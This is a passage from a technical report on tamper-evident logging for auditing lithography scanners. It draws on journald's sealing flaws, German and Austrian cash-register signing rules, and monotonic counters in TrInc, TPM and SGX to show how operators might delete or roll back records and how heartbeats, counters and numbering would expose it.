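It then erases the individual code along with the old key, and keeps only the newest *μ*. A thief who wants the log to end at record 26 needs *μ*₂₆, but he finds only *μ*₂₈ and cannot run the hash backwards to recover the earlier value. The machine also writes an opening record and registers it with the trusted machine, so that nobody can delete the whole file and deny that it existed. When the log ends properly, the machine writes a closing record and erases its last key. A log with no closing record either was interrupted or is still running.

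Ma and Tsudik also built versions with signatures. On a 2008 laptop, the fastest of three took 5.55 milliseconds to sign a record and update the key. Checking 10,000 records took about 21 seconds. At that speed, an inspector could check a month of the example scanner's records, 144,000 in all, in about five minutes.

The running tag's protection depends on the thief arriving late and finding only the newest tag. But an operator has access to the stored log every day. He can copy the file just after record 26, while *μ*₂₆ is current, and give the inspector that copy weeks later. The running tag passes because nothing in the copy is forged. The inspector can reject it only by knowing how far the log should extend by then.

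Ma and Tsudik mention that a machine could reveal missing entries by writing to its log at a fixed rate. They set this approach aside because events on a computer come irregularly, and a fixed rate would waste processing power and storage. Bellare and Yee's 1997 work on secure logs came closer to that approach. By Ma and Tsudik's account, the scheme ended each period with a special entry giving the number of entries in that period. The later history of journald shows why every period needs this entry, even an empty one.

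### The two missing checks in journald

Forward-secure sealing reached journald in the summer after the original proposal. Poettering's *journald* commit (2012), dated 13 August, added the keys and seals but left verification for later. Journald changes the key at fixed intervals, called epochs, rather than after every entry. An epoch lasts 15 minutes by default. At the end of each epoch in which something happened, journald computes a MAC over the new entries, called the seal, and moves on to the next key. The seals are numbered consecutively, so removing one from the middle leaves a gap. The administrator keeps a verification key on another computer. Journald's key generator can jump straight to the key for any epoch, so the administrator can check part of a log without deriving every earlier key.

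The newest entries have no protection until their epoch ends. The example scanner processes 50 wafers in a 15-minute epoch, so an operator who broke into the logging unit could alter up to 50 records that the unit had not yet sealed.

Dörre and Ottenhues, in *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, found that the verification program rejected entries newer than the epoch of the key that had sealed them, but not older ones. Suppose the exposure records went into a journald log and an intruder took over the machine at 06:05. The intruder would have the key for 06:00 to 06:15 and could use it to seal a false version of record 26, whose time is 00:07:30. The program would report no problem, because the seal would be valid for its epoch and record 26 would not be too new. An intruder could forge entries for any past date this way, even though the old keys had been destroyed.

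The fix is to check that every entry sealed with a key has a timestamp within that key's epoch, so a 06:00 key is valid only for entries from 06:00 to 06:15. Journald itself never seals old entries with a new key, so the stricter check raises no false alarms.

The verification program also had no check for missing epochs. If nothing happened during an epoch, journald moved on to the next key without writing a seal, so the program had to accept gaps and could not tell whether an epoch had been idle or deleted. Suppose the scanner works from midnight and, at 06:05, the same intruder deletes everything from 00:30 to 06:00 and lets logging resume. The log then has seals for the first two epochs of the day and for the epoch that begins at 06:00. The 22 epochs between them covered 1,100 wafers, but the log looks the same as if the scanner had been idle. Schneier and Kelsey's original scheme would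 have exposed the resumed logging, because it tied each key to a place in the log. Journald tied keys to the clock, so the intruder could resume at the current time with a key he actually had.

Dörre and Ottenhues solve this by ending every epoch with a block marked as final, even when the block is empty. The machine destroys the epoch's key as soon as it writes that block. The verification program requires one final block for each epoch, and the intruder cannot make the 22 missing ones because their keys are gone. They proved that, with both repairs in place, anyone who gets the program to accept a false log of epochs completed before the break-in must have forged an underlying MAC.

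They also found a fault in how journald displays the log. The file contains indexes that let a reader pick out, say, all the messages from one service. The seals do not cover these indexes and the program did not fully check them, so an intruder could make sealed entries disappear from a filtered view. An inspector should therefore compute a scanner's totals from the records themselves, not from an index or summary supplied with them.

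The fixes took most of a year. Dörre and Ottenhues wrote to the developers of systemd, the software suite that includes journald, in January 2023, but the replies stopped in March. They published their findings in June. Someone then marked the flaws' entries in the public vulnerability register as "disputed", and they were still marked that way when the pair's paper appeared in 2025. In August 2023 the two submitted code for the two main fixes. The developers accepted both that autumn, and systemd 255, released on 6 December, included them.

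The accepted version of the second repair is weaker than the proposal. Journald writes an extra seal whenever it shuts down, and the new check requires at least one seal per epoch but doesn't verify that it is the final one. If journald had stopped and restarted during the last full epoch before a break-in, the intruder could still delete whatever was logged after the restart. That would be a rare coincidence on an office computer, but a scanner's operator controls the power and could restart the logging unit at any time, so a scanner log would need an explicit mark on each epoch's final seal.

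Journald's seals are still in use. Ghaf's *Forward Secure Sealing* describes a platform that runs the parts of a device in separate virtual machines, each with its own sealing keys, and verifies the logs every time the device starts. According to Ghaf's *Forward Secure Sealing for Audit Logs*, an attacker can still delete an entire journal, and any tampering goes unnoticed until the next verification.

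### Heartbeat records for a scanner

For a scanner, the equivalent of the empty final block is a heartbeat record, which the logging unit writes at fixed intervals whether or not the machine has exposed anything. No published design for a scanner does this. In the running example, the unit could write one every 15 minutes, recording the number of the latest exposure record, the number of exposures since the last heartbeat, and the machine's state. It would chain and sign these heartbeats like exposure records. The 96 heartbeats a day, or 35,040 a year, would add 2 per cent to a full year's exposure records, so Ma and Tsudik's worry about wasted resources does not apply.

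The inspector now knows that the log for a 30-day month should contain 2,880 heartbeats. If the operator cuts off the last two days and says that the scanner broke down, 192 heartbeats are missing. A broken scanner does not explain the gap, because the logging unit should have kept reporting that the scanner was down. The operator would have to claim that the unit failed as well. Submitting a copy of last month's log also fails, because it contains no heartbeats for this month.

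A log with heartbeats still needs a rule about gaps, because logging units will sometimes lose power, even with a battery. One reasonable rule would be to count every missing heartbeat as 15 minutes of full production, or 50 wafer passes, unless the operator can show otherwise. The two missing days would then count as 9,600 passes, enough to expose the dozen critical layers of 800 wafers on an EUV machine. The inspector can work out beforehand how much unrecorded production a looser rule would allow. Forgiving gaps of up to 1 per cent of the month would allow 7.2 hours, or 1,440 passes, enough for the critical layers of 120 wafers.

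When a Linux computer wakes from sleep, the repaired journald fills in seals for the epochs it missed. This is harmless because a sleeping computer does nothing worth logging. A scanner, however, can run while its logging unit is off. After a power cut, the unit should therefore write a distinct type of record that gives the start and end of the outage and states that the scanner was not observed during it. The unit should never fill the gap with ordinary idle heartbeats.

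Heartbeats also help detect the slow clock described earlier. A logging unit whose clock loses 2 per cent writes about 58 too few heartbeats in 30 days, and an inspector who reads the log on site will see the shortfall by comparing the count with the number expected from the calendar. Heartbeats don't reveal that an operator has disconnected the unit from the scanner, because the unit would keep writing them on schedule and record the scanner as idle.

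### Records lost before signing

All these schemes protect a record only after the machine has authenticated it. On a busy computer, events wait briefly in a queue before that happens, and an intruder who gains control quickly enough can remove the evidence from the queue. Schneier and Kelsey noted a related gap in their own scheme, where an intruder who gains control before the machine has destroyed the current key can rewrite the current entry.

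*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) tries to close this window with a system called Nitro. It runs inside the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and authenticates each event as it happens, before the event enters any queue. Like Ma and Tsudik's scheme, it keeps a running tag, so that deleting the newest entries shows. A running tag alone reveals that something in the log is wrong but not where, so Nitro occasionally saves a copy of the tag to the log. An auditor can then trust everything before the last saved copy that still matches. Unencrypted copies would give a forger the old tags he needs to cut the log short, as happened in an earlier system called KennyLoggings, so Nitro encrypts each copy with a value that it uses once and then discards.

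Speed also matters for security, because overloaded logging systems drop events. In seven stress tests, Nitro lost 0 to 2.17 per cent of its log data, while QuickLog2, the best earlier system of this type, lost 31 to 98 per cent. Nitro also ran 10 to 25 times more efficiently in stress tests and 2 to 10 times more efficiently under everyday workloads. Some of the gain came from compact entries, which averaged 24 bytes in one test, compared with 850 for the standard Linux audit program.

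A scanner that writes one record every 18 seconds will never overload its logging unit, so these speeds matter little here. The order of operations is still worth copying. The operator can suppress exposure reports at the plant's host computer, so the unit should take its signal directly from the scanner and sign each record immediately.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a variant, Nitro-R, which discards repeated events before signing them. It cut redundant entries by 88 per cent in stress tests and by about half in everyday use, and reduced overhead by a further 24 and 11 per cent respectively. They recommend the plain version where integrity matters most. A scanner log should keep its repetitions, because an inspector wants to count thousands of nearly identical exposures.

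### An operator who holds the unit from the first day

Journald, Nitro and the 1998 scheme all address the easier case, in which an intruder takes over a machine that was trustworthy until then. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that no security measure can protect entries written after an attacker has control, because the machine will then log whatever the attacker wants. Cryptography can reveal deletion but not prevent it, and can reveal it only if the machine eventually contacts the trusted one.

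Forward security protects only the exposure records made before the operator extracts the signing key from the scanner's logging unit. If he extracts it on the tenth day of a 30-day month, the first 48,000 records are safe, but he can forge the remaining 96,000. No records are protected if he gets the key before the first exposure. The unit's casing and electronics must therefore delay extraction long enough for forward security to be useful.

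The inspector may also be unable to tell when a break-in happened. Schneier and Kelsey imagined that the machine would log attempts to open its casing, and that a successful attacker would try to delete those entries and fail. But an attacker who gets in unnoticed has no need to delete anything and can simply continue the log, which they called the main limitation of their work. The attacker could also log a fake break-in hours after the real one, which would lead the inspector to trust entries from the hours between.

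Destroying old keys is also harder when the operator owns the hardware. Dörre and Ottenhues remark that reliable erasure is a research subject in itself. If the operator can copy the unit's memory after record 25, he keeps *A*₂₆ even if the unit later erases its own copy. Preventing this requires hardware whose secrets cannot be copied and counters that nobody can turn back.

The other defence is to get evidence out of the operator's hands quickly. Schneier and Kelsey describe this as a trade-off that the designer can adjust, with the machine reporting more often if break-ins are expected more often. They concede that a machine with a reliable, constant connection wouldn't need their scheme, because it could send each entry away as it was written. A scanner would produce at most a few megabytes of records a day, so bandwidth is no obstacle. Operators are more likely to object to handing over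 production data in real time.

Hashes would meet most of that objection. *Accountability of Things* (Koisser and Sadeghi, 2023) proposes that smart devices send the hash and time of each log entry to an outside "log notary", such as the device's manufacturer or a regulator. Every hour the notary condenses what it has received into about 8 kilobytes per device, which it can later use to locate an altered part of a log to within a second. At that rate one scanner would need about 70 megabytes a year. The scheme tolerates an unreliable connection because the device also chains its entries to cover the time between reports. Once the notary has the hash of record 26, stealing the key no longer helps an operator change that record undetected.

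Logs for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, have the same limits. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) accepts Schneier and Kelsey's boundary between entries made before and after a break-in. It also criticises Amazon's log service for cloud customers, which protects its files with hashes but relies on Amazon to run the service honestly. That assumption fails if Amazon is a party to the dispute, and a scanner's operator would be a party to nearly every dispute about its log.

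An outside notary still receives only what the logging unit recorded. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), also about AI agents, measures a system that grants no permission until the record is safely stored. A scanner could have a similar interlock that prevented it from exposing a wafer until the logging unit confirmed that it had stored a record. Unplugging the unit would then stop production. The operator could get around the interlock only by altering the scanner's own controls, which is harder than pulling out a cable and leaves changes that an engineer could look for.

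## German and Austrian cash registers: numbered and chained records enforced by law

Shopkeepers have possession of their tills from the first day, as operators do of their scanners. A shopkeeper who wants to evade tax has a reason to make the till look less used than it was. Germany and Austria require shopkeepers to connect a signing device to the till. The German device numbers its records in two separate series, while the Austrian one links each receipt to the previous one. Both countries also had to decide what a shop should do when its device fails.

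Germany's national metrology institute, PTB (2013), quoted a warning that tax offices could no longer detect false cash figures from the newest electronic tills, because an owner could change the stored data without leaving provable traces. In December 2016 the German parliament passed a law against such changes. Since 2020 the law has required most electronic tills to have a certified security device, called a TSE after its German initials.

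### How the German device numbers a sale

A TSE consists of a security module that signs records, a storage medium, and a standard interface to the till. The Federal Office for Information Security, BSI, sets the technical requirements. The finance ministry explains the legal duties in a decree, the Bundesministerium der Finanzen's *Neufassung des Anwendungserlasses zu § 146a AO* (2023). Each sale is a "transaction" with up to three steps:

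1. When the sale begins, the till notifies the TSE at once. The TSE assigns the next transaction number, raises its signature counter by one, and signs a record that includes the time.
2. If the details change, the till sends an update within 45 seconds. The transaction number stays the same, and the signature counter rises only if the TSE signs the update. Ordinary till receipts skip this step.
3. When the sale ends, the TSE signs the amounts and the time. The transaction number stays the same and the signature counter rises by one.

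The customer's receipt shows both numbers, both times and the final signature, either in print or in a QR code.

Training entries, immediate cancellations, abandoned receipts and unfinished orders must go through the TSE too. Otherwise an owner could enter a real sale in training mode and keep the money. Events that don't affect whether the accounts are complete, such as a change in screen brightness, need no record.

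The KassenSichV, the regulation under the 2016 law, requires owners to keep records "chained" so that gaps are visible. According to the Bundesministerium der Finanzen, the chaining comes only from the transaction number and the signature counter, not from a hash chain. An owner may move records from the TSE to an archive and then clear the TSE's storage, but must keep the signed record of every step, because discarding any would leave gaps in the numbering.

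In BSI's *Common Criteria Protection Profile Security Module Application for Electronic Record-keeping Systems (SMAERS)* (2025), the security module has an application that assigns transaction numbers and a separate cryptographic component that holds the signing key, the clock and the signature counter. The module also signs records that don't belong to a sale, such as configuration changes. These records get the next signature counter value but no transaction number.

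The older text of the regulation on Gesetze im Internet, the German government's law website, lists the transaction number among the required data but not the signature counter. An amendment of November 2025, the Bundesrat's *Zweite Verordnung zur Änderung der Kassensicherungsverordnung* (2025), adds the counter. The explanatory notes describe this as a clarification, since the devices had always supplied the counter.

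### How an auditor checks the numbers

An invented extract from a restaurant's log might look like this:

| Signature counter | Transaction | Event | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | 240 | Sale begins | 12:01:10 |
| 502 | 240 | Sale ends | 12:02:30 |
| 503 | 241 | Sale begins | 12:03:05 |
| 504 | none | Clock corrected | 12:03:20 |
| 505 | 241 | Sale ends | 12:04:00 |
| 506 | 242 | Sale begins | 12:05:40 |
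| 507 | 242 | Sale ends | 12:06:15 |

BSI expects tax inspectors to check the signatures, both series of numbers and the times. In practice this could go as follows:

1. Verify every signature, and confirm that the key belongs to a genuine device registered for this till.
2. Sort the records by signature counter. The number is part of what the device signed, so sorting undoes any reordering of the file.
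3. Look for missing and repeated values. Two identical copies of record 505 are harmless. Two different records numbered 505 mean that someone has copied the key or restored the device to an earlier state.
4. Read down the times, which should never run backwards except at a clock correction.
5. Check that every sale took the next transaction number and has one beginning and one end.
6. Compare the last number in the log with the number now on the device.

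The last step detects truncation, such as the deletion of records 506 and 507. A provision quoted by BSI (2018) allows inspectors to enter business premises unannounced during working hours, so they can read the device before the owner has time to prepare. They can also buy a coffee, keep the receipt, and look for that sale in the log months later.

With two series of numbers, the auditor can distinguish cases that look alike in one:

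| What happened | Transaction numbers | Signature counter |
|---|---|---|
| The owner deleted all of sale 241 | 241 is missing | 503 and 505 are missing |
| The owner deleted only the end of sale 241 | 241 never ends | 505 is missing |
| The owner deleted the clock correction | No fault | 504 is missing |
| A waiter abandoned sale 241 and nobody deleted anything | 241 never ends | No fault |
| The owner restored the application to an earlier state, and it issued 241 twice | 241 appears twice | No fault |

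An owner could delete the end of a sale and say the customer had walked out if the records had no signature counter. If they had the counter but no transaction number, the owner could admit that record 503 was missing but claim it was only a technical message.

A fault in the numbering does not prove fraud. NWB's *Handbuch zur Kassenführung*, a guide for practitioners, notes that the real audit often starts when records are out of time order or a certificate check fails, and the auditor looks for the cause.

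### Austria's chained receipts and running total

Austria's RKSV regulation has required tills to sign their receipts since April 2017. The signatures follow JSON Web Signature, a common format for signed data listed in the regulation's technical annex, *Detailspezifikationen*. Each receipt also contains a shortened hash of the previous signed receipt, so the receipts form a hash chain. The first receipt has no predecessor, so the till uses a hash of its own identification number instead.

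The difference from Germany matters most if an owner extracts the signing key. A German owner could then replace record 505 with a false one with the same number, and no other record would contradict it. An Austrian owner would also have to re-sign every later receipt, and customers already hold the originals.

Every Austrian receipt also includes the till's total turnover to date. Suppose three sales of €20, €35 and €15 bring the total to €1,020, €1,055 and €1,070. If the owner removes the second receipt, the hash chain breaks, and the total rises by €50 after a sale of only €15. The auditor can therefore tell that €35 is missing, whereas a gap in serial numbers would show only how many records are missing.

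The till encrypts the running total with a key that the owner gives to the tax authority when registering the till. Customers and competitors can't read the total on a receipt, but the authority can compare two receipts issued months apart and calculate how much the till recorded between them.

Owners must also produce a receipt for zero euros when they start using the till, at the end of each month, and when they retire it. The December receipt serves as the annual receipt, which the owner must submit to the tax authority for checking. Zero receipts resemble the heartbeat records proposed earlier for scanners, but come once a month instead of every 15 minutes.

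### Failures and replacements

An owner who wants to hide sales may blame missing records on a broken TSE. The Bundesministerium der Finanzen lets a shop keep using its till while the TSE is down, as long as the owner acts promptly to repair it. The owner must document when and why the TSE was out of service, though the till may do this automatically. Receipts must show the outage, for instance by having no transaction number. If only the printer fails, the shop must continue to record sales in the till.

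It is reasonable to let a bakery keep selling when the small electronic part that signs its records fails. But sales made during the outage are unsigned, so a dishonest owner can edit them and has a reason to make the part fail.

Austrian tills handle outages somewhat better. During an outage, receipts carry a failure notice instead of a signature but remain in the hash chain. When the signing device works again, the till issues a signed zero receipt. The owner can falsify the unsigned receipts before then but not afterwards, because the zero receipt is chained to them. The owner must report outages of more than 48 hours to the tax authority.

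BSI also considers the possibility that an owner interrupts the connection between the two parts of the security module, either to create gaps or to conceal forged data. A lost message could use up a signature counter value and leave a gap without any tampering, so an owner who could cause such losses at will could blame them for any missing record. The module therefore processes one record at a time. If the connection fails, it accepts no new records until it has passed a self-test and the cryptographic component has signed everything outstanding. Where the parts communicate over a network, they should store each message until the other side acknowledges it and be able to resend it without creating a duplicate. BSI accepts that some data may still be lost, but only in rare circumstances that nobody can reliably exploit.

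Replacing the device starts a new series of transaction numbers. A TSE's serial number is the hash of its public key, and BSI ties the transaction numbers to that key, so they restart at zero when the key changes. An auditor then has two series to check and needs to know where the first should end and when the second should begin. Otherwise an owner could discard the last week of the old series and claim that the device had failed a week earlier.

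Owners must notify the tax office within a month of acquiring or retiring a till, even if the retired till has been lost or no longer exists. Each notice lists every till at the premises, with its serial number and that of its security device. An inspector can therefore detect an unreported till without cryptography, by comparing the number of tills on site with the number listed.

Germany had no official data when the finance ministry wanted to know how many taxis had INSIKA, an earlier signing system that many taxi owners installed before the present rules. The notes to the Bundesrat amendment put the number at an estimated 13,600 or so of the country's 54,000 taxis, based partly on the assumption that 5 per cent of those outside Hamburg and Berlin had it.

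A device can also lose its approval while it still works, for example when researchers find a vulnerability. BSI (2021) therefore created a temporary certification for devices already in use. According to BSI, this gives owners time to return the devices to regular certification or retire them in an orderly way. An agreement on scanners would need a similar rule, since a flaw in one model of logging unit could affect every plant at once.

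### Sales that never reach the till

A restaurant owner can still take cash without entering the sale. This is the simplest way to cheat and probably the most common, and no signing device can prevent it. BSI states that the security module offers no protection if the owner doesn't use the till as the law requires.

There is little evidence of how much fraud the devices have prevented. Court cases cover only individual tills, and the German legislature does not seem to have compiled systematic evidence. Even if auditors found fewer deleted sales, the drop would be hard to interpret, because owners may have switched from deleting sales to never recording them. The German and Austrian systems are therefore good evidence that a government can require signed, numbered records from a very large number of unwilling owners, but poor evidence that those records are complete.

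Both countries try to use customers as a check by making shops issue receipts. German customers can decline them, and the shop need not keep the ones they leave behind, whereas Austrian customers must accept the receipt and carry it out of the shop. In either country, a customer who gets a discount for paying without a receipt has no reason to help.

German taximeters have a stronger check. Whenever a taxi starts or ends a period as "free" or on a break, the taximeter sends the TSE the taxi's total distance driven. This total increases even if the driver carries a passenger without starting the meter. If the log shows 40 kilometres driven as "free" between the end of one fare and the start of the next on the same street, the driver could have carried a passenger off the meter. Taximeters also record their totals when the driver switches them on and off. A model with no switch-on event must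 make such a record at least once every business day.

### Numbering a scanner's records

A scanner's logging unit could combine these features, though no published design does. A signature counter would cover everything the unit signs, including heartbeats, clock corrections, software updates and outages. Exposure records would keep their own numbers, as in the running example. Each lot would also have a number and signed start and end records, so an interrupted lot would show as open because it has no end record.

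On a full day, the example scanner exposes 192 lots. The unit would sign 4,800 exposure records, 384 records for the starts and ends of lots, and 96 heartbeats, so the signature counter should rise by 5,280 plus the number of unusual events. Test wafers, repeated exposures and aborted exposures should take numbers from the same series as production wafers. With a separate series, or none, the operator could label secret production as testing, much as a shopkeeper might misuse training mode.

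Every record should also include a running total of fields exposed, taken from a counter inside the scanner that keeps counting when the logging unit is disconnected. This total would reveal the earlier trick of unplugging the unit after record 28 to print 33 wafers. If the total was 2,800 fields at record 28, it should be 2,900 at record 29, but it would be 6,200. An operator could defeat this check by also stopping or resetting the counter, so the counter would need its own protection, preferably by being built deep into a part the scanner cannot work without, such as the light source.

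The same total would make the outage record proposed earlier more useful. Suppose the unit loses power as soon as it has signed record 28, at 00:08:24, and starts again six hours later. Its first new record could contain:

| Item | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Last record before the outage | Record 28, its hash and the signature counter | Shows that nothing is missing before the outage |
| Start and end | 00:08:24 to 06:08:24 | Fixes the length of the unobserved period |
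| Field total at each end | 2,800 and 2,800 | Suggests that the scanner was idle |
| Unsigned records from other equipment | Their number and a hash of them all | Stops later changes to the operator's account |
| Cause and repair | Failed power supply, engineer's name | Gives the inspector something to check |

If the second total were 122,800, the scanner would have exposed about 1,200 wafers during the outage. The inspector should also compare outages over time, because a unit's power supply could plausibly fail once but not every month just before a reporting deadline.

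Before it is replaced, the old unit would have to sign a closing record containing its final counter values, the field total and the new unit's public key. The new unit's opening record would contain the hash of that closing record and the field total, and its numbering could start from one. If the old unit is too damaged to sign, the inspector would have to use the last log head received from it and treat everything since then as an outage. The inspector should also remove the old unit, because it may still contain a working key.

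Germany gives businesses a month to report a new or retired till, which would be far too long here. In a month at full production, the example EUV scanner could print the dozen critical layers of 12,000 wafers. The operator should have to report a failed unit within hours, and an interlock could stop the scanner until an inspector has registered the replacement.

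## Security chips and the restored backup: counters that cannot be turned back

Two different records with the same number can reveal that a till was restored from a backup, but a scanner operator who restored the logging unit would show the inspector only one of them. The remedy is a monotonic counter, which a chip can raise but never lower. However, the memory that stores the counter wears out, and a power cut can leave the counter and the log mismatched.

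### Why Monday's copy still verifies

Suppose the operator tries the rollback described earlier. They copy the logging unit's storage on Monday, just after record 25, and restore the copy once the scanner has exposed all 25 wafers of lot B. Records 26 to 50 disappear, and the unit gives the next wafer's record the number 26.

The restored log's hash chain and signatures still verify because the unit produced them itself. Encrypting the storage makes no difference, since the operator can copy and restore data without reading it. Heartbeat records make the restore harder to hide, because the log has none for the time spent on lot B. But the operator can blame a power failure, and the unit will log an ordinary outage because it has lost everything it recorded since the copy. The scanner's running total of fields would contradict that explanation unless the operator had also restored the memory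 holding the total.

Cloud computing has the same problem. Many customers run programs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor that the computer's owner is not supposed to read or alter. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman) points out that this protection applies only while the program runs. Once the power is off, the owner can replace the program's stored data with an older version. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues) gives the example of Signal, a messaging app that lets users back up their keys under a short PIN. A protected program in the cloud counts the wrong guesses. A dishonest cloud company could make a few guesses, crash the program, restore the old count and guess again.

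### A signature that uses up a number

Levin, Douceur and colleagues (2009), in *TrInc*, describe a small device that contains little more than a counter and a private key. To sign a record, it receives the record's hash *h* and a requested new counter value. It refuses if the new value is lower than the current one. Otherwise it signs

(device identity, counter identity, old value, new value, *h*)

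and moves the counter to the new value. It will never sign another hash for the same step, so each signature uses up its number for good.

For a scanner, the inspector would require each record to raise the counter by exactly one. If the counter and the record numbers start out equal, restoring Monday's copy has this effect:

| Event | Record | Old counter value | New counter value |
|---|---|---|---|
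| Last record before the copy | 25 | 24 | 25 |
| First wafer of lot B | 26 | 25 | 26 |
| Last wafer of lot B | 50 | 49 | 50 |
| First wafer after restoring the copy | 26 again | 50 | 51 |

In the log the operator presents, record 25 leaves the counter at 25 and the next record starts from 50. The 25 missing values correspond to the 25 wafers of lot B. The operator could instead withhold the new record and present Monday's log as current. The inspector would then send the device a nonce, and the device would sign it with 50 as both the old and the new value, which shows the counter's current value without changing it.

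The operator might also delete the counter and create a new one starting at zero. TrInc gives each new counter an ID from a master count that also never decreases, so the new counter's ID would differ from the one the inspector had registered.

Some systems leave the counter out of the signature. Their protected program reads the counter at startup and stops if the stored data carry a lower value. This is enough for a cloud customer who trusts the program. A counter value in every signature serves an inspector better, because anyone can check it years later.

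Levin and colleagues also show that a device of this kind could hardly be simpler. If it must sign *n* different messages but has fewer than *n* internal states, it will at some point return to an earlier state. It then has no record of what it signed in between, so it can sign a message that conflicts with one of those. To prevent this, it needs at least log₂ *n* bits of storage. The example scanner would produce about 35 million wafer records in 20 years, which takes only 26 bits.

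### Keeping the log inside the device

TrInc simplifies an earlier design, A2M, which *Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007) proposed for servers that might give their users false answers. An A2M device holds the newest part of the log itself. It accepts new entries but has no command to replace one, and it links the entries in a hash chain that covers their positions. When a reader asks for the end of the log and supplies a nonce, the device signs the nonce, the last entry and the log head together. An owner who has cut off the newest entries can't produce this signed answer.

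Chun and colleagues list five ways to build A2M, including a separate program and a virtual machine. All five can resist an infection of an honest owner's computer, but only protected hardware and a service run by someone else can also resist a malicious owner. A scanner log would have to use one of those two.

A scanner version of A2M should leave out the command that lets the owner skip positions and restart the chain from a value of his choice. With that command, two logs can have the same log head and still differ further back.

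Levin and colleagues built both designs on the same type of smartcard. Adding an entry took 188 milliseconds with TrInc and 552 with A2M. Looking one up took about a hundredth of a millisecond with TrInc and 304 milliseconds with A2M, because TrInc keeps the log on an ordinary disk, protected by signatures, whereas A2M has to query the card. TrInc is therefore more practical for a scanner log that will grow for years.

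In a separate test, a TrInc signature with a private key took 230 milliseconds. The example scanner finishes a wafer every 18 seconds, so even this old card could sign every wafer record, though not every exposure, since exposures come 180 milliseconds apart. With a shared secret key the card took 129 milliseconds, which is fast enough for every exposure, but whoever issued that key could forge records.

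### Counters in ordinary computers

Many computers already contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with its own keys and a little permanent memory. The industry standard, TCG's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2014), includes a command that raises a 64-bit counter. Unlike TrInc, a TPM raises a counter with one command and signs the value with another, so an operator who could send commands straight to the chip could have it sign two different hashes at the same counter value. To prevent this, the logging unit would have to enclose the chip and control every command that reaches it.

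A TPM also has a clock and counts its own restarts. wolfSSL's *TPMS_CLOCK_INFO*, a page of documentation for programmers, lists the four values:

| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| clock | Milliseconds for which the chip has had power |
| resetCount | Number of full restarts |
| restartCount | Number of returns from sleep or hibernation since the last full restart |
| safe | Whether the chip can rule out having already reported a later time |

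The clock stops when the chip has no power, so it does not give the date. The chip saves the clock's value to permanent memory only periodically, so after a sudden power cut the clock may resume from an earlier value. The last field shows when this may have happened.

The restart count is useful because restoring a copy normally means restarting the unit. If the count has risen by five and the log has only two outage records, the operator has three restarts to explain. A computer's owner can normally clear a TPM, which resets these counts to zero, so the logging unit would have to block that command too.

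Intel offered counters as part of SGX, the TEE in many of its processors. Cen and Zhang, in *Trusted Time and Monotonic Counters with Intel Software Guard Extensions Platform Services*, explain how they worked. A protected program kept all the counters in an ordinary database and stored a single hash of it in a separate controller on the computer, in memory designed to resist replay, so an old copy of the database would no longer match the hash. If the program found the database corrupt or lost its secure pairing with the controller, it started a new database and every existing counter disappeared.

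Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) found in *ROTE* that reinstalling Intel's software or removing the battery that preserves a computer's basic settings deleted all the counters. An operator could easily do either. If a scanner's counter disappears, the unit should stop until an inspector registers a new one.

Matetic and colleagues found that incrementing an SGX counter took 80 to 250 milliseconds, depending on the computer, and reading one took 60 to 140. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) reports 60 milliseconds per increment. TPM counters are about as slow, at roughly ten increments a second according to *Trust Management as a Service* (2020). These delays severely slow a busy payment system but would hardly affect a scanner that needs one increment per wafer.

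### How long a counter lasts

Wear is a more serious limit for a scanner, because the permanent memory that stores these counters wears out after a limited number of writes. Matetic and colleagues found that an SGX counter became unusable after 1.05 million writes, and *Trust Management as a Service* puts the limit for TPM counters between 300,000 and 1.4 million.

The example scanner makes 20,000 exposures an hour. If each one raised an SGX counter, the counter would last 1,050,000 / 20,000 = 52.5 hours. Raising it less often gives these lifetimes at full production:

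| The counter rises once per | Increments a day | TPM, low estimate | SGX | TPM, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 480,000 | 15 hours | 52.5 hours | 70 hours |
| Wafer | 4,800 | 62.5 days | 219 days | 292 days |
| Lot | 192 | 4.3 years | 15 years | 20 years |

An operator could also wear the counter out on purpose. An SGX counter incremented every 250 milliseconds would fail in about three days. The logging unit should therefore limit how often anything can raise the counter, and early failure should count against the operator.

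*RouTEE* (2020), a design for a payment network, would limit the use of its counter by raising it once per batch of operations. A scanner's logging unit could do the same for each lot. It would chain and sign the 25 records as usual, then raise the counter once after the last one and sign the new value together with the log head, which fixes all 25 records. Raising the counter at every heartbeat as well would shorten the 15 years to 10.

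However, the counter does not protect an unfinished lot. The operator can copy the storage as lot B begins, expose 24 of the lot's wafers, cut the power and restore the copy. The counter has not changed, so the restored log still matches it, and the operator can repeat this as often as he likes.

To limit this, the unit should also raise the counter and write a record every time it starts. It should keep the current log head in its working memory, so that nobody can swap the storage while it is running. Each restored copy then hides at most 24 wafer passes and leaves a restart record in the log. To hide 12,000 passes, enough for the critical layers of 1,000 wafers on an EUV machine, an operator would have to restart the unit 500 times.

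### When the power fails between two writes

Raising the counter and storing the record are separate writes, and the power can fail between them. Suppose the log ends at record 26, the counter is at 26, and the unit is about to add record 27.

If the unit raises the counter before writing the record, a power cut between the two steps leaves the counter at 27 and the log at 26, just as if the operator had deleted record 27. An inspector who treats the mismatch as a deletion may accuse an honest operator, but one who accepts the mismatch lets any operator delete the newest record by cutting the power, or the newest 25 records if the counter rises only once per lot.

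If the unit releases the signed record before it advances the counter, a power cut between the two steps leaves record 27 in the log and the counter at 26. After restarting, the unit can sign another record 27 with different contents. The operator then has two valid versions and can choose which to show.

TrInc avoids both outcomes by keeping its last few signatures, perhaps ten, in the device's permanent memory. It saves each new signature there, raises the counter, and only then releases the signature. If the power fails before the counter rises, the device discards the unreleased signature when it restarts. If the power fails later, the unit can request the signature again. The unit must save the full record before requesting the signature, because the device keeps only the record's hash.

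Nimble, a cloud service that helps programs detect rollback, uses a similar order. A program saves its new data in ordinary storage, signed and marked with the next number, and then registers a hash of the data with Nimble. After a crash, the saved data can be at most one step ahead of the registered hash. If it is ahead, the program registers the missing hash before it does anything else.

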